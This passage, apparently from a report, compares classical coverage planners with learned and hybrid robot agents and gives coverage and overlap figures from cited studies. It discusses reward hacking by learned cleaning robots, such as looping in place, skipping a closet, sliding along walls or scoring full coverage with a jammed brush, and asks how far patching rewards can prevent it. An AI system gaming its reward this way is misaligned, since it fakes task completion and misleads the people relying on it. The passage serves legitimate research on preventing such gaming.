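If the map is known and accurate, a designer may not need a learned policy. One classical planner splits the floor into regions without obstacles and covers each with a back-and-forth pattern before moving to the next. Others lay a grid over the floor and visit every cell, with cells small enough that visiting the centre covers the whole cell. Such a planner doesn't maximise a reward, so there is no reward for it to game by looping or skipping the closet.

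A conventional path planner is not necessarily slower than a learned agent. Jonnarth and colleagues compared their learned mower with the backtracking spiral algorithm (BSA), which had the complete map in advance. Over six lawns, BSA took 229 minutes to reach 90 per cent coverage and 270 to reach 99 per cent. The learned mower, which had to build its map as it went, took 310 and 409. A route planner that also started without a map, and repeatedly planned a path through the cells visible so far, was slower than the learned mower, taking 498 minutes to reach 99 per cent.

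The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the map. Heydari and colleagues tested BA*, a planner that moves in zigzags until it has no free floor beside it and then takes the shortest route to the nearest uncovered area. They ran it in three simulated rooms with a realistic model of a robot and its laser sensor. They also tested a learned agent and a hybrid that kept the zigzags but let a learned agent choose the routes between them.

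| Method | Coverage in the three rooms | Overlap in the three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| BA* | 90.6%, 79.6%, 81.4% | 81%, 87%, 92% |
| Learned agent | 86.3%, 89.5%, 85.3% | 33%, 17%, 33% |
| Hybrid | 90.6%, 90.6%, 90.6% | 21%, 14%, 32% |

BA* missed about a fifth of the floor in two of the rooms and repeated far more ground than the others. In a separate grid-world test, the researchers made the obstacle sensor report some free cells as obstacles and some obstacles as free. BA*'s overlap rose sharply with the error rate, while the learned agent's stayed about the same.

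The hybrid is efficient and also leaves less room for gaming. While there is free floor next to it, the robot follows a fixed pattern, so the learned part cannot make it rock back and forth there. The learned part can still go wrong between zigzags, when it chooses among covered cells. The experiment also seems not to have tested the hardest part of the job, covering the last 10 per cent of the floor. The training runs ended at 90 per cent coverage, and the hybrid's identical figures suggest that the test runs did too.

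A designer who prefers a learned robot can still use a planner as the trusted policy in an occupancy penalty, or as the benchmark that the learned policy has to beat on both coverage and time.

### How far patching can go

Repairing scores one exploit at a time is easiest to defend in tasks like coverage, where the floor is finite, the known exploits are few, and a simulator can compute what the robot actually covered. A designer can also test each new version of a reward before any training, as in the table of revisit penalties, by writing the known exploits as fixed policies and checking that a full sweep outscores them all. This test takes minutes and would have exposed the problem with the closet. The repairs can also bring large measured gains, as when Jonnarth and colleagues added the total variation reward for mowing.

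A list of exploits, however, contains only those that someone has thought of, so a designer who had never thought of sliding along walls would not have tested for it. Each repair also changes the reward for everything else the robot does, as the revisit penalty did, so the designer has to run the whole list again after every change. Patching is also limited in theory, because under the strict definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a patched coverage score remains hackable if it still ranks some policies differently from the goal and the agent may act at random.

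Patching can still help despite this limit, because a full sweep can still be the best policy under such a score. A designer can get close to a score with that property for a robot's path over a known floor. This is harder for the parts of the job that the path leaves out. A robot that drives the full path with a jammed brush gets 100 per cent on every version of the score in this section, however accurately the camera tracks it.
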